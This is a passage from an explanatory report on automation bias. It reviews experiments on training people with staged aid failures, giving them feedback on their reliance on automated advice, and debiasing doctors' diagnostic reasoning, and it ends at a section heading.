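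The medical students in the prescribing experiment received only a general warning to double-check the alerts. A more specific notice might state that the software has no data on medicines approved in the past three months, and that doctors should read the interactions page in the drug reference before prescribing one of them. This would tell doctors when to check even if no alert appears, which Skitka's lesson could not do. It might therefore also reduce omission errors, but none of the experiments here tried it.

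Specific information also has to be usable. Bo and colleagues also tried highlighting the words to which the language model had assigned the lowest probability when generating its advice. On the reasoning questions, people followed bad advice less often with highlighting than without it (38% against 56%), but apparently followed good advice less often too (52% against 66%, a difference that could be chance). A low-probability word is not necessarily part of a mistake, and people had no way to tell when it was.

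The evidence for specific notices is still limited. Blanchard and colleagues found no study that compared risky and safe kinds of content within one experiment, so nobody has shown that people direct their checking to the cases that need it. People may also stop checking whatever the notice leaves out, which matters most after a software update has changed where the aid fails. Before a specific notice can be written, someone has to collect the aid's errors and sort them to find a pattern. If there is no pattern that a user could recognise, the notice can give only the aid's local error rate and the quickest way to check an answer.

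## Letting trainees meet the aid's failures in practice

Trainees easily forget a warning that an aid makes mistakes when the aid keeps being right. If an aid is right in 98% of cases, about two in three trainees who practise on 20 ordinary cases will see no errors, and their own experience will contradict the warning. Practice without errors is unlikely to overcome complacency, and Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concluded that simple practice does not overcome it.

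Failure exposure avoids this problem by planting errors in the practice cases. Four experiments, with 180 people in total, have tested it in simulated control rooms. They give good evidence that meeting a failure makes people check more, but only for the kind of failure they met.

### The task and the aid

Three of the experiments used the Berlin life-support simulation. The simulated system automatically keeps the oxygen, pressure, temperature and other conditions of a spacecraft cabin within set limits. Occasionally a valve leaks or sticks, or a sensor breaks. A master alarm then lights up, and the participant has to work out the cause and choose the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the participant may have to control the affected part by hand. The alarm light then turns green if the repair was the right one and stays red otherwise.

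Participants also record the carbon dioxide level every minute and click on a "communication link" icon as fast as they can whenever it appears. These extra tasks make the simulation a fairer test, because Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention.

The aid both raises the alarm and names the fault, and either function can fail. If the aid misses a fault without raising an alarm, trainees have to catch it by opening readings while everything seems fine. The aid can also raise a real alarm but name the wrong cause, which trainees catch by opening a few particular readings and comparing them with the aid's diagnosis. The computer log of opened readings records both kinds of checking.

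### Practice with false diagnoses

The first Berlin experiment had 24 participants. All of them heard that the aid could fail, but only some saw it give false diagnoses during training. According to Bahner and colleagues' report of the second experiment, this group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard the warning, but did not open more readings while the aid was silent. The researchers did not regard this exploratory analysis as conclusive, and it prompted the second experiment.

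There is much less evidence on commission errors. Manzey and colleagues report that 21% of participants (five people) followed a false diagnosis in the test. If the two groups were equal in size, the difference between them could have been statistically significant only if all five were in the group that had not experienced failures in training.

Still, people who followed the false diagnosis had generally checked less on earlier faults, so more checking is a reasonable sign that errors would fall.

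### Practice with missed alarms

The second experiment reversed the training. In a four-hour session, Bahner and colleagues taught students to find and manage faults without the aid. On another day, the students practised with the aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. For half of the students, the aid caught all ten. For the others, it missed two but diagnosed the other eight correctly. To make sure that these students noticed the misses, the experimenter had them write down every fault and told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done. The experiment therefore tested practice with failures combined with feedback on them.

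The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and the thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

In the two minutes before each of the first nine faults, when nothing seemed wrong, students who had practised with the aid's misses opened an average of 19.1 readings a minute, compared with 14.4 for those who had only heard the warning. When the aid first missed a fault, 18.2% of the students who had practised with misses overlooked it, compared with 80% of the others. The percentages fit two students out of 11 and eight out of ten, so the groups were tiny, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be chance.

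At the second miss the figures were 18.2% and 22.2%, apparently because the other students had learned as much from one miss in the test as they would have from the training. Exposing trainees to failures in practice is therefore most useful where the first failure at work could be disastrous. If an aid fails often and harmlessly, its users will probably learn the same lesson on the job, provided they find out about the failures.

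The training had no effect on how students handled the aid's diagnoses. Over the first nine faults, both groups opened about 60% of the readings relevant to checking them. At the last fault, 74% of students followed a false diagnosis, and they came almost equally from both groups. By then every student had been through two missed alarms in the test itself, so the last fault does not cleanly compare people with and without experience of misses. But the 74% is more striking because the aid had failed all of these students at least twice within the past hour or so. About 80% of those who followed the false diagnosis had not checked it fully.

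The share of people who follow a false diagnosis varies widely among experiments with this simulation, from about a fifth to three-quarters. Only comparisons within an experiment show what training did, so the difference between the 74% here and the 21% in the first experiment is not evidence that practice with misses makes people worse.

### One false diagnosis at the start

Reichenbach and colleagues tested the effect of exposing trainees to a single failure. After two days of training without the aid, 88 students had a short introduction to it in which all its diagnoses were correct. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis in the next session was false. The aid then diagnosed either five or 20 faults correctly, over about half an hour or two hours of work, before giving a false diagnosis at the end.

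The table divides the 11 students who followed the last false diagnosis by what they had experienced before it. Each of the four groups had 22 students.

| Experience of the aid | After five right diagnoses | After 20 right diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| No earlier failure | 6 | 3 |
| One false diagnosis at the start | 0 | 2 |

Almost all of the overall fall in commission errors appeared in the students tested after half an hour, where the early failure cut the errors from six to none. After two hours, it cut them only from three to two. Groups of 22 are too small to prove that the benefit had faded, and Reichenbach and colleagues found no significant effect of the number of right diagnoses. But the experiment doesn't show a benefit after two hours either, although people often cite the overall fall as evidence that a single failure protects for hours. That fall would no longer have been statistically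 significant if one more student with the early failure had made the error.

The results for checking are firmer. Among the students who worked for two hours, those who had met the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings while the aid was right, compared with 92.0% for those who hadn't. The gap didn't narrow measurably over the four half-hour blocks. The more thorough students also didn't take measurably longer to accept or reject a diagnosis.

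Reichenbach and colleagues explain the effect by two opposing kinds of experience. Each right diagnosis makes people trust the aid a little more and check it a little less, and nothing bad happens when they check less. A failure has the opposite, much stronger effect. They estimated that it took about 20 right diagnoses to restore the trust lost after one early failure.

The students encountered the failure during the working session and had no instructor to discuss it with, so this was not training in the usual sense. A trainer could easily stage a similar early failure.

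### A test one week later

All of the Berlin tests took place on the same day that trainees encountered the aid's failures. A later experiment, also in simulated process control, tested participants a week after training. Its 45 participants trained for three and a half hours with one of three versions of an automatic fault-repair system. One version was completely reliable, another detected every fault but gave wrong diagnoses, and the third missed some faults. In the test, everyone worked for three hours with automation that failed in both ways.

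People who had trained with missed faults were very likely to accept a false diagnosis. This agrees with the result of Bahner and colleagues, but here the training was longer and the test came later. Across the experiment, false diagnoses also led to many more errors than missed faults did. The training left the three groups with different levels of trust in the automation, but these differences disappeared during the test.

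Practising with missed faults may even have made some people more willing to accept diagnoses. Over hours of training, the system missed faults, but whenever it reported one, it was right about the cause. Trainees may have learned that they needed to watch for faults but could leave the diagnosis to the machine. Or the training may have had no effect on how they treated diagnoses. Either way, a course that covers only missed faults can leave people as vulnerable to false diagnoses as if they had never taken it.

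### Learning which function fails

People in these experiments learned that a particular function of the aid fails, not that the aid fails in general. Practice with false diagnoses made them check diagnoses, and practice with missed alarms made them watch the system while the aid was silent. Neither kind of practice measurably improved the other kind of checking.

Bahner and colleagues regard this as a strength, because trust that follows the record of each function is more accurate than trust or distrust of the whole machine. During practice, their students had seen the alarm fail twice and the aid make eight correct diagnoses. It was reasonable to conclude that the alarm needed watching and the diagnoses did not, and if the diagnoses had been perfect, checking them more would have wasted effort. The conclusion was wrong only because the practice gave an incomplete picture of the aid. The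 students had been warned about all failures, but most evidently gave the warning less weight than the correct diagnoses they had seen.

A second reason to expect narrow protection, unrelated to trust, is that watching for missed alarms and checking diagnoses are different activities, done at different times and with different readings. Someone who gets into the habit of glancing at the gauges every minute has not practised comparing a nitrogen flow with a proposed diagnosis. Bahner and colleagues also found that the students who overlooked missed alarms were no more likely than the rest to follow the false diagnosis. With 23 students, the study could have missed a moderate link, but the result does not support the idea that some people are generally careless and that a trainer could identify and correct them.

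Protection may not always be this narrow. Bahner and colleagues mention an experiment by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray in which distrust did spread from one function of a system to another. Researchers who study simple warning devices distinguish compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is relaxing when it is silent. They disagree about whether missed alarms and false alarms affect the two separately. A trainer who counts on the lesson spreading is therefore taking a risk, and planning for it not to spread requires only some additional practice cases.

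This also helps to explain why experts disagree about failure exposure. Lyell and colleagues, writing about prescribing software, list it among the remedies for automation bias that have had little success, while Bahner and colleagues call it an effective countermeasure. Lyell and colleagues are right if success means that people stop making errors of every kind, but there is favourable evidence, though from small groups, that exposure reduces errors of the kind that people practised. Manzey co-wrote the 2010 review that was discouraging about training, but recommended in the 2012 paper on the Berlin experiments that operators gain practical experience of an aid's failures.

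### Which failures to stage

Bahner and colleagues advise that training cover every function of the aid and every way each can fail, so a trainer has to start by listing them. For prescribing software, the list might include alerts about interactions, allergies and doses. Each type of alert can fail to appear when it is needed or appear when it isn't, which already makes six entries. Users may not divide up the software as its designers do, and the Berlin experiments compared only two functions that were easy to tell apart. When it is unclear whether an entry covers one kind of failure or two, splitting it is safer than assuming that practice with one will cover both.

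There may not be time to cover every entry. In the experiment with the week's delay, false diagnoses caused more errors than missed faults did, which suggests giving them priority. But in the experiment by Bahner and colleagues, students without failure exposure did about equally badly at both, overlooking the first miss in 80% of cases. The harm each failure would do at work is probably a better guide than either result.

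Within each function, trainers should choose some cases that are laborious to check, because trainees who can catch every practice failure with a quick glance will learn that a quick glance is enough. In the first experiment of Manzey and colleagues' 2012 paper, students opened 97.6% of the necessary readings when confirming a diagnosis took two readings, and 93.1% when it took three or four. For the hardest faults, which also required them to operate controls and see what happened, they completed 91.1% of the steps. Shortcuts on these faults were most common with the most automated version of the aid, which carried out the whole repair once the student had agreed to it. Students using it mostly looked at the readings but left out the control actions.

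In the same experiment, students opened fewer of the useful but non-essential readings over time, while they kept opening the essential ones about as often as before. This was an efficient way to check, and a trainer who marked it as carelessness would teach people to waste time. Trainers need to know the smallest set of checks that can settle each case and judge trainees against that.

### How many failures

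None of these experiments compared different numbers of failures, so we don't know how many trainees should meet. One false diagnosis was enough to raise checking for two hours, and two missed alarms in ten faults made a large difference at the next miss. These results suggest that a few failures of each kind can have a large effect, at least over a few hours.

Including more failures gives trainees more practice in recognising them, but it also teaches them to expect errors more often. A trainee who meets two failures in ten cases may conclude that the aid is wrong a fifth of the time. If its real error rate is one in a hundred, that trainee may spend too much time checking or refuse good advice. Training at the real rate would take too long, because a trainee would need 600 cases to meet six failures. The simplest solution is to tell trainees afterwards that the practice contained far more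 errors than usual, and to give them the aid's real error rate. This may not fully correct their impression, because the experiments on stated accuracy showed that such figures have some influence but that people rely more on what they observe.

Neither Bahner and colleagues nor Reichenbach and colleagues report how often their students refused correct diagnoses. The students probably did so rarely in this simulation, because they could settle almost any doubt within seconds by checking the readings. Many other aids are harder to check, and trainees could refuse a considerable amount of good advice from them.

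### When the failures should come

Trainers usually introduce an aid by showing it at its best. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues also began this way, with ten correct suggestions that, as *Augmentation or erosion?* explains, were meant to establish the system's credibility. A vendor's demonstration with carefully chosen cases gives people much the same start. But the experiment had no comparison group that saw an error early, so it can't show how much of the later fall in accuracy came from the flawless opening.

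Reichenbach and colleagues found that a false diagnosis on the very first fault led to more thorough checking for the rest of the session, which supports introducing a failure early. But they did not compare an early failure with one halfway through training, so the benefit may come from meeting a failure at any point.

Research on first impressions of AI systems suggests that early failures can make people rely on a system too little. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (2020), a study of how the order of good and bad outputs affects users, cites earlier work by the same researchers in which both good and bad first impressions changed how far people relied on a system. It also cites Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues, who found that people who had seen an algorithm make a mistake tended to avoid it and prefer a human. *To Err Is AI!* (2024) tested something close to failure exposure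 with AI advice. It gave people a debugging exercise to teach them that an AI system is not always reliable and its explanations are not always informative. The exercise was meant to help them rely on the system more appropriately, but the researchers link their results to earlier evidence that a bad first impression leads people to underestimate an AI system and use it less.

These experiments do not repeat the Berlin design with newer technology, so they neither confirm nor refute its findings. The two sets of findings may also conflict less than they appear to. Trust fell after an early failure in Berlin too, but the students there had learned to diagnose faults by hand before they saw the aid, and they could check its diagnosis with a few clicks. People who cannot check an aid's advice can act on a loss of trust only by following the advice less, whether it is right or wrong.

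If that explanation is correct, the order of the lessons matters most. Trainees should first learn to do the task without the aid, or at least to carry out the check that exposes its errors. The failures can then come early in their practice with the aid, before they see a long run of correct advice and conclude that checking is pointless. After the failures, they should check enough correct advice in the same way to learn that the aid is usually right.

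### Pointing out each failure

Trainees who don't notice a failure learn the wrong lesson, because they take it for another success. Some failures are easy to notice. In the Berlin simulation, a student who accepted a false diagnosis and sent the wrong repair order would see the alarm light stay red. Missed alarms are less obvious, which is why Bahner and colleagues had their students record every fault and then told them how they had done.

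Chatbots and many diagnostic aids give no visible sign when they are wrong, and in the study by Jones and colleagues, people who weren't given the right answers did not learn to discount a chatbot that was always wrong. A chatbot arguing for a true claim had an advantage over one arguing for a false claim only when the person was already confident of the true answer. Trainees seldom are, since they are still learning the task. Letting them use a faulty aid and trusting them to notice its errors would probably achieve nothing, however many errors it made.

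The trainer therefore has to reveal each failure. The experiments don't show whether it is better to do this immediately or at the end of a practice unit, as in Berlin. Doing it immediately has practical advantages, because the trainee still remembers what was on the screen and the trainer can ask what they looked at and what it showed before giving the answer. Many of the Berlin students who followed false diagnoses had opened the right readings without taking them in. If told only that the aid was wrong, they might open the same readings just as inattentively next time. Showing them the reading that contradicted the diagnosis, and what it would have been if the diagnosis were true, gives them something specific to look for.

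For doctors about to start using prescribing software, a session built on these findings might begin with ten cases in which they look for harmful medicines using only the drug reference. They would then work through 30 cases with the software switched on. Its output would be right in 24 cases, but it would fail to flag a harmful medicine in three and raise a false alert in another three. The first failure would come within the first five cases. After each failure, the trainer would ask which page the doctor had read, then show the line that revealed the error. At the end, the doctors would learn the software's real error rate. The experiments support the parts of this plan to different degrees, but none of them tested the whole, so the hospital should try it on a small group first and count both the wrong alerts that doctors catch and the right ones they refuse.

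## Giving people feedback on results and on their own reliance

Seeing an aid fail once teaches trainees about that case, but feedback over many cases can show them how good their own judgement is, how good the aid is, and whether they follow it at the right times. People are often poor at working this out for themselves. In an experiment that MIT News reported on in June 2026, people judged news with an AI's help. About a quarter felt that they were improving while their performance declined, and about a fifth gradually moved from relying on themselves to passively accepting the AI's guidance.

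Trainers can give three kinds of feedback, which need different evidence:

| Feedback | Example | What it can teach | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | "The fault was a leaking valve, so your diagnosis was wrong." | How to do the task, and what a wrong answer looks like | A known right answer for each case |
| Feedback on accuracy | "The aid was right in 180 of 200 cases. You were right in 160 without it." | Whether the aid is generally better than the person | Many cases with known answers, including some that the person did alone |
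| Reliance feedback | "You followed 6 of 10 wrong recommendations and refused 4 of 90 right ones." | Whether the person accepts or refuses advice too readily | Known answers, a record of each decision, and enough errors by the aid |

### Telling people the right answer

In a training simulator, whoever sets up the case knows the answer, but at work the answer may come late or never. Jones and colleagues point out that financial or career advice can take a long time to prove right or wrong, that a business decision can fail for many reasons besides the advice, and that some historical or personal questions are never settled.

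Even when people learn the results, they may find out about only some of the aid's errors. If a clinic biopsies mainly patients whom the aid flags, its doctors will soon find out about false alarms but may not hear about a missed tumour for years. They will therefore get plenty of feedback on commission errors but almost none on omission errors.

Researchers have rarely tested outcome feedback directly. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed 74 studies of people working with AI. According to idw's press release on the work, *Human learning is an underestimated factor in the success of human–AI teams* (2026), only 10 of the studies gave any feedback, and none compared feedback with no feedback in the same experiment. In studies that gave both feedback and explanations of the AI's advice, people working with the AI tended to do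 better than either the people or the AI alone. With explanations but no feedback, they did worse than the better of the two alone. Feedback without explanations made no clear difference.

This pattern is suggestive, but the studies also differed in their tasks and AI systems, and with only ten studies it is hard to separate the effect of feedback from other differences. Feedback also doesn't guarantee appropriate reliance. In *Adjust for Trust* (2025), people learned the right answer after each of 30 decisions, yet on one task over-reliance still averaged about 35% and under-reliance about 41%. The study had no comparison group that went without the answers, so we can't tell from these figures whether the feedback helped.

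### Adding the reason

An explanation may matter because being told that an answer was right or wrong helps little with the next case. Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?*, showed people pairs of meals and asked which had more fat, protein, carbohydrate or fibre. Each person answered three questions on each of eight facts, such as that avocados are a significant source of fat. The first question measured what they already knew, and the last measured what they had learned.

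People answered the middle question either alone or with help from a simulated AI. When they answered alone, they were then told whether they were right, with or without a one-line reason. The kind of AI help differed between the three experiments, which had 251, 268 and 221 participants. The table shows the average change from the first question to the last, where 1 means the largest possible gain and 0 means no change.

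| At the middle question | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong, no reason | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| Right or wrong, with the reason | 0.33 | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| AI gives its answer and the reason first | 0.21 | – | – |
| Person answers, then AI gives its answer and the reason | – | 0.12 | – |
| AI gives only the reason | – | – | 0.34 |

Seeing the AI's answer helped people with the current question, but they learned no more than people who were told only whether they were right. People who saw only the AI's reason had to work out the answer themselves, and they learned about as much as people who got full feedback. A repeat of the third experiment with new participants gave the same pattern.

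Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the advice can reduce overreliance, but in the second experiment it did not make them learn from the advice. Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people may have accepted or rejected the AI's answer without working through the reason given for it. A trainer who wants trainees to learn from a case should therefore have them use the reason, for example by asking which reading the aid's diagnosis fails to explain.

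These experiments tested knowledge of nutrition, not reliance. The AI was always right, so participants had no wrong advice to reject, and the last question came within minutes. Someone who has learned that avocados are fatty should be better able to reject advice that says otherwise, but this still needs testing. People who said they enjoyed hard thinking gained more from the reason alone (0.39) than people who enjoyed it less (0.26), so some trainees may need more guidance.

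### Comparing the aid's record with the person's

A person who can't tell which of an aid's recommendations are wrong should follow it only if it is right more often than they are, so they need to know both its accuracy and their own. In the speed-dating experiments, people appeared to make roughly this comparison once they had seen both scores.

People who aren't given a fair count of an aid's errors can judge it by the few they remember. In *The role of trust in automation reliance* (2003), Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues ran three studies in which students at Cameron University looked for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated aid. The students trusted the aid at first, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted even a reliable one, unless they were given an explanation of why it might err. Students given that explanation trusted and used the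 aid more, even when this was unwarranted.

Explaining an aid's mistakes can also lead trainees to excuse them. For example, a trainee who is told that the software often misreads blurred images may feel reassured and forgive the error. The explanation is more useful when the trainer also says how common blurred images are and what to do with one.

People may not change what they do even after seeing a full comparison of their own record with the machine's. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, distinguish people who misjudge whether they or the machine would do better from people who know and still choose the worse option. In later work, including an experiment published in 2007, they called the first an appraisal error and the second an intent error. Feedback on accuracy can correct an appraisal error, but someone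 making an intent error already has that information.

Intent errors can lead people to rely on automation too much or too little. A clerk may know that the software misreads handwritten forms but accept its reading because checking takes five minutes. A specialist may overrule an aid out of pride, despite knowing that it does better than she does on a certain kind of scan. In *Effects of Human—Machine Competition on Intent Errors in a Target Detection Task*, Beck, McKinney and colleagues (2009) examined this second kind of error, underuse. They expected people who were more invested in performing well unaided to be less willing to use automation, and named this the John Henry effect, after the folk hero who raced a steam drill.

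Before showing people more scores, a trainer should therefore ask them whether they or the aid does better on a given kind of case. If the clerk already answers correctly, a shorter check or more time will probably help more than more scores. For the specialist, a scoreboard that sets staff against the aid could make things worse.

### The logical-reasoning tutorial

Feedback can also correct people's view of their own ability. He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested this with 249 people who answered hard multiple-choice questions about short arguments. For each question, people chose an answer, saw the AI's advice and could then change their answer. They answered six questions, then four, then six more, and after each set of six they estimated how many they had got right.

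The middle four questions were the tutorial. Half of the people saw the right answer to each question and, if they had got it wrong, an explanation of why that answer was right and theirs was wrong. The others did the same four questions without feedback. Some people in both groups also saw highlighted phrases meant to explain the AI's advice, but the highlighting made no measurable difference.

Among the 87 tutorial participants whose first estimate was off, the average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. He and colleagues selected these people for that initial error, so some of them would have come closer on a second try without any tutorial. The analysis did not compare them with similar people who had no tutorial.

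The same problem affects the most worrying result. People who had underestimated themselves fell from 73% accuracy before the tutorial to 55% after it, while those who had overestimated themselves rose from 46% to 51%, a change that could be due to chance. He and colleagues suggest that the underestimators became overconfident, or lost faith in the AI after seeing it make mistakes. But luck could produce much of this pattern, because a person who happens to guess well on six questions is more likely to count as an underestimator and will probably do worse on the next six.

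The comparison between people with and without the tutorial avoids this problem, and it found no significant effect on accuracy or reliance in the last six questions. Liu later reanalysed the questions on which the AI was wrong and estimated that, after adjusting for people's first answers, the tutorial changed their final accuracy by −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −8.9 to +6.0). The tutorial could have helped or harmed a little, but a large benefit is unlikely.

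Knowing more about their own accuracy may not help people, for the same reason that a stated accuracy figure may not. Someone who learns that they get about three out of six questions right still doesn't know which answers those are.

The tutorial may also have given a poor impression of the AI, whose advice was wrong on two of the four tutorial questions but only two of the six in each main set. People averaged 56.9% on the main sets and would have scored about ten points higher by always following the AI. Many of them needed to learn to accept more advice, and a tutorial in which half the advice was wrong was unlikely to teach them that. He and colleagues recommend that tutorials show the strengths of both the person and the AI, as well as their weaknesses.

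### Telling people how they use advice

Feedback on reliance addresses the problem more directly, but the closest recent test had a disappointing result. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, Tatasciore and Loft (2025) had people manage uncrewed vehicle missions by agreeing or disagreeing with automated advice. When their trust was inappropriate, some participants received feedback telling them to take their time and check the information on the display carefully. Everyone used both a less and a more transparent version of the automation.

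The feedback did not make people's decisions about the advice more accurate, and it did not add to the benefit of transparency. The more transparent version alone improved accuracy, and people decided faster and found the work less demanding. Because a message to "check carefully" has the same weakness as a general warning, the result is stronger evidence against this kind of message than against telling people which errors they made.

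Asking people to reflect is no substitute for feedback. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), reflecting on their own confidence did not substantially improve how well people matched their reliance to the AI's correctness, and they still tended to follow it when it was wrong. Showing them the AI's confidence did improve the match. Reflection gives people no new evidence about their decisions, so someone who is confident in a wrong answer may stay confident in it.

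A better test would compare different kinds of feedback on the same task. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, gave no feedback but proposes such a comparison as future work. People would be told the true answer, the AI's accuracy, or how both they and the AI did, to see whether they learn about the AI, themselves, or neither. No published experiment appears to have told people how often they followed wrong advice and rejected correct advice, and then tested them again weeks later.

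### Two chances in 40 cases

Ordinary work gives people very little evidence about their own overreliance. If an aid gives wrong advice in 5% of cases and a supervisor reviews 40 of a doctor's cases, the review will include two cases with wrong advice on average. By chance, about 13% of such reviews will include no cases with wrong advice, and another 27% will include only one.

Suppose the doctor follows wrong advice half the time. If a review includes two wrong recommendations, there is a one in four chance that she rejected both, and her feedback would show a perfect record. Even with 400 cases and 20 wrong recommendations, her score would typically be about 11 percentage points away from her true rate. The supervisor also can't tell which of her errors the aid caused unless she recorded an answer before seeing the aid's advice.

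The same 40 cases give her much more feedback on underuse than on overreliance. If she rejects one in ten of the 38 right recommendations, she will learn from the review about four times that she should have followed the aid, and only about once that she should not have. Each message is accurate, but together they may teach her to accept advice more readily, even if accepting wrong advice does far more harm than rejecting right advice.

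A practice set can correct this imbalance. One session with 20 wrong and 40 right recommendations would give the doctor as many chances to catch the aid's errors as 400 ordinary cases. The trainer should report the two rates separately and give the aid's real error rate, as after any practice with extra failures. At work, a department could pool 40 cases from each of ten doctors to learn how often doctors accept wrong advice, although this would not show which doctors need help. Each doctor would get more chances to catch errors if the department used seeded failures, which are known errors placed in routine work and revealed afterwards.

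The feedback should also include what to do differently. For example, a doctor might be told, "You followed 9 of 20 wrong alerts and rejected 3 of 40 correct ones. In six of the nine, you did not open the drug reference. In the other three, you opened the right page but missed the line on dosage." The doctor can then practice opening the reference and finding the dosage line. Researchers have not yet compared feedback this specific with a simple score.

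## Teaching clinicians to correct their own reasoning errors

Feedback on a doctor's errors requires someone else to know the right answer, so medical teachers have tried to train doctors to catch errors in their own thinking as they make them. This training is called cognitive debiasing. In most of the research, doctors diagnosed written cases without an automated aid, so the findings apply to automation bias only by analogy. The research is still useful because some trials tested people one to three weeks after the training, which is rare in studies of automated aids, and because researchers have debated whether people need better habits of thought or more knowledge.

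Most debiasing courses start from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic judgement (System 1) from slow, deliberate reasoning (System 2). Experienced doctors recognise most illnesses quickly and correctly, but fast judgement can go wrong in predictable ways, called cognitive biases. A doctor may judge a diagnosis likely because a similar case comes easily to mind (availability bias), or accept her first idea without checking it properly (premature closure). The courses aim to help doctors notice when this may be happening and switch to slower reasoning.

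### Two ways to question a diagnosis

Suppose a man becomes breathless two days after an operation. Surgery raises the risk of blood clots, so his doctor immediately suspects one in the lung. *Teaching Critical Thinking* (Royce, Hayes and Schwartzstein, 2018) uses a similar case to illustrate premature closure. The patient in that case has fluid in the lungs, which a fuller examination would have shown.

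A cognitive forcing strategy is a rule that makes the doctor stop and consider something she would otherwise skip. She first monitors her own thinking and notices that she settled on a clot within seconds. She then names the bias that may be at work, here premature closure, and tries to counter it, for example by asking herself a set question. The Rheumatologist's *Debiasing Strategies* suggests three: what is the second most likely diagnosis, which diagnosis can she not afford to miss, and what kind of error is most likely in this setting? The first might lead her to think of fluid in the lungs. A forcing strategy can also be a rule for one specific situation, such as ordering the same three tests for every adult with chest pain whose condition is getting worse.

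Deliberate reflection, a procedure that Sílvia Mamede and colleagues developed, takes more work and doesn't involve naming biases. *Learning deliberate reflection in medical diagnosis* describes the steps. The doctor writes down her first diagnosis, then lists the findings that support it, the findings that speak against it, and the findings she would expect if it were right but which are absent. She then thinks of other diagnoses, makes the same three lists for each, and judges which is most likely. For the breathless man, with some invented details, the lists might look like this:

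| | Clot in the lung | Fluid in the lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Findings for | Recent surgery, breathlessness, low oxygen | Breathlessness, low oxygen, crackles in both lungs, four litres of fluid by drip since surgery |
| Findings against | Crackles in both lungs | No history of heart disease |
| Expected but absent | Pain on breathing in, swelling in one leg | Swollen ankles |

The crackles and the four litres of fluid help her choose between the diagnoses, since breathlessness and low oxygen fit both. She would now rank fluid in the lungs above a clot, though she would still need to rule out the clot.

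The forcing strategy prompts a doctor to look for another diagnosis, while reflection also makes her compare that diagnosis with the patient's findings. Both depend on what she already knows. If she doesn't know what crackles in both lungs suggest, she will gain little from writing them down.

### A seminar on biases

In *Ineffectiveness of cognitive forcing strategies to reduce biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Sherbino, Kulasegaram and colleagues (2014) tested forcing strategies with 191 senior medical students on a four-week emergency medicine rotation at McMaster University in Canada. They modelled the teaching on the work of Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician and leading advocate of debiasing who has catalogued 32 biases.

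In the first week, 145 students attended a 90-minute seminar in groups of about 15. They learned about availability bias and search satisficing, which means stopping the search after finding one obvious problem. They practised the forcing strategy on cases and got feedback. The other 46 students had the same 90 minutes for private study. More than three weeks later, both groups took a computer-based examination that included six cases designed to test the training.

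Two of the cases had a second diagnosis that was easy to miss. One X-ray, for instance, showed both a broken bone in the hand and a dislocated finger joint. Of the trained students, 52% looked for a second diagnosis, compared with 48% of the others, and about half of those who looked found it. In another two cases, the correct diagnosis was an uncommon one that was easy to mistake for a common one, and 45% of each group got it right.

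The last two cases had only one diagnosis, to test whether the training made students search too much. It apparently did not, but 64% of the trained students and 77% of the others named a second problem that did not exist. Both groups reported a second problem at least as often when there was none as when there was one. These students couldn't tell a real second injury from a normal part of the picture, so a reminder to keep looking was not what they needed.

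The trial does not rule out a modest benefit, because it had a good chance of detecting only a difference of 20 percentage points or more. Sherbino and colleagues also assigned whole rotations to the seminar or to private study without randomising them. The delay probably doesn't explain the result, since their earlier pilot study found no benefit immediately after the training, though it lacked an adequate comparison group.

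The students may also have been too inexperienced. *A cognitive forcing tool to mitigate cognitive bias* (O’Sullivan and Schofield, 2019) describes a randomised trial in which volunteer medical professionals of varying seniority from the UK, Ireland and North America solved online cases designed to induce bias. A review of debiasing research by Monash Health (2020), an Australian health service, describes a trial that matches this one and reports no measurable effect on bias. In interviews where doctors thought aloud, however, the forcing strategy seemed to improve the quality of their reasoning.

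### Reflecting on cases that look familiar

Deliberate reflection has better results. *Effect of availability bias and reflective reasoning on diagnostic accuracy* describes a 2010 experiment by Mamede and colleagues in Rotterdam, in which 36 residents (doctors in specialist training) first evaluated the diagnoses of six cases. They then quickly diagnosed eight new cases, four of which resembled earlier cases but had different diagnoses. Finally, they diagnosed those four again, using reflection.

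On the quick diagnoses, second-year residents scored 1.55 out of 4 on the cases that misleadingly resembled earlier ones and 2.19 on the others, as availability bias would predict. First-year residents showed the opposite pattern, scoring 2.03 and 1.42. Each year had only 18 residents, so this difference needs confirming. Reflection raised scores on the misleading cases to 2.03 for the second-years and 2.31 for the first-years.

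The gain was at most half a case out of four, and some of it may have come from seeing the case a second time, because no group looked again without the reflection steps. The study also didn't test training, since the researchers told the residents to reflect while the case was in front of them and didn't check whether they would do it unprompted a week later.

The bias is also hard to produce reliably. In *Exposure to Media Information About a Disease Can Cause Doctors to Misdiagnose*, 38 residents read a Wikipedia entry about a disease. Six hours later, they scored 0.56 out of 1 on cases that looked like that disease, compared with 0.70 on cases that resembled one they had not read about. But *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy* used Mamede's method with 117 residents and found no significant bias. Those residents also reached correct diagnoses faster than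 wrong ones, in 115 seconds on average against 129. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that most errors come from haste, though it doesn't prove that slowing down is useless, because hard cases take longer and produce more errors.

*Educational strategies in the health professions to mitigate cognitive and implicit bias*, a review of teaching methods, describes an experiment on dengue fever by Li and colleagues in which availability bias led residents to wrong diagnoses that reflection did not always correct.

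### Practice with look-alike diseases

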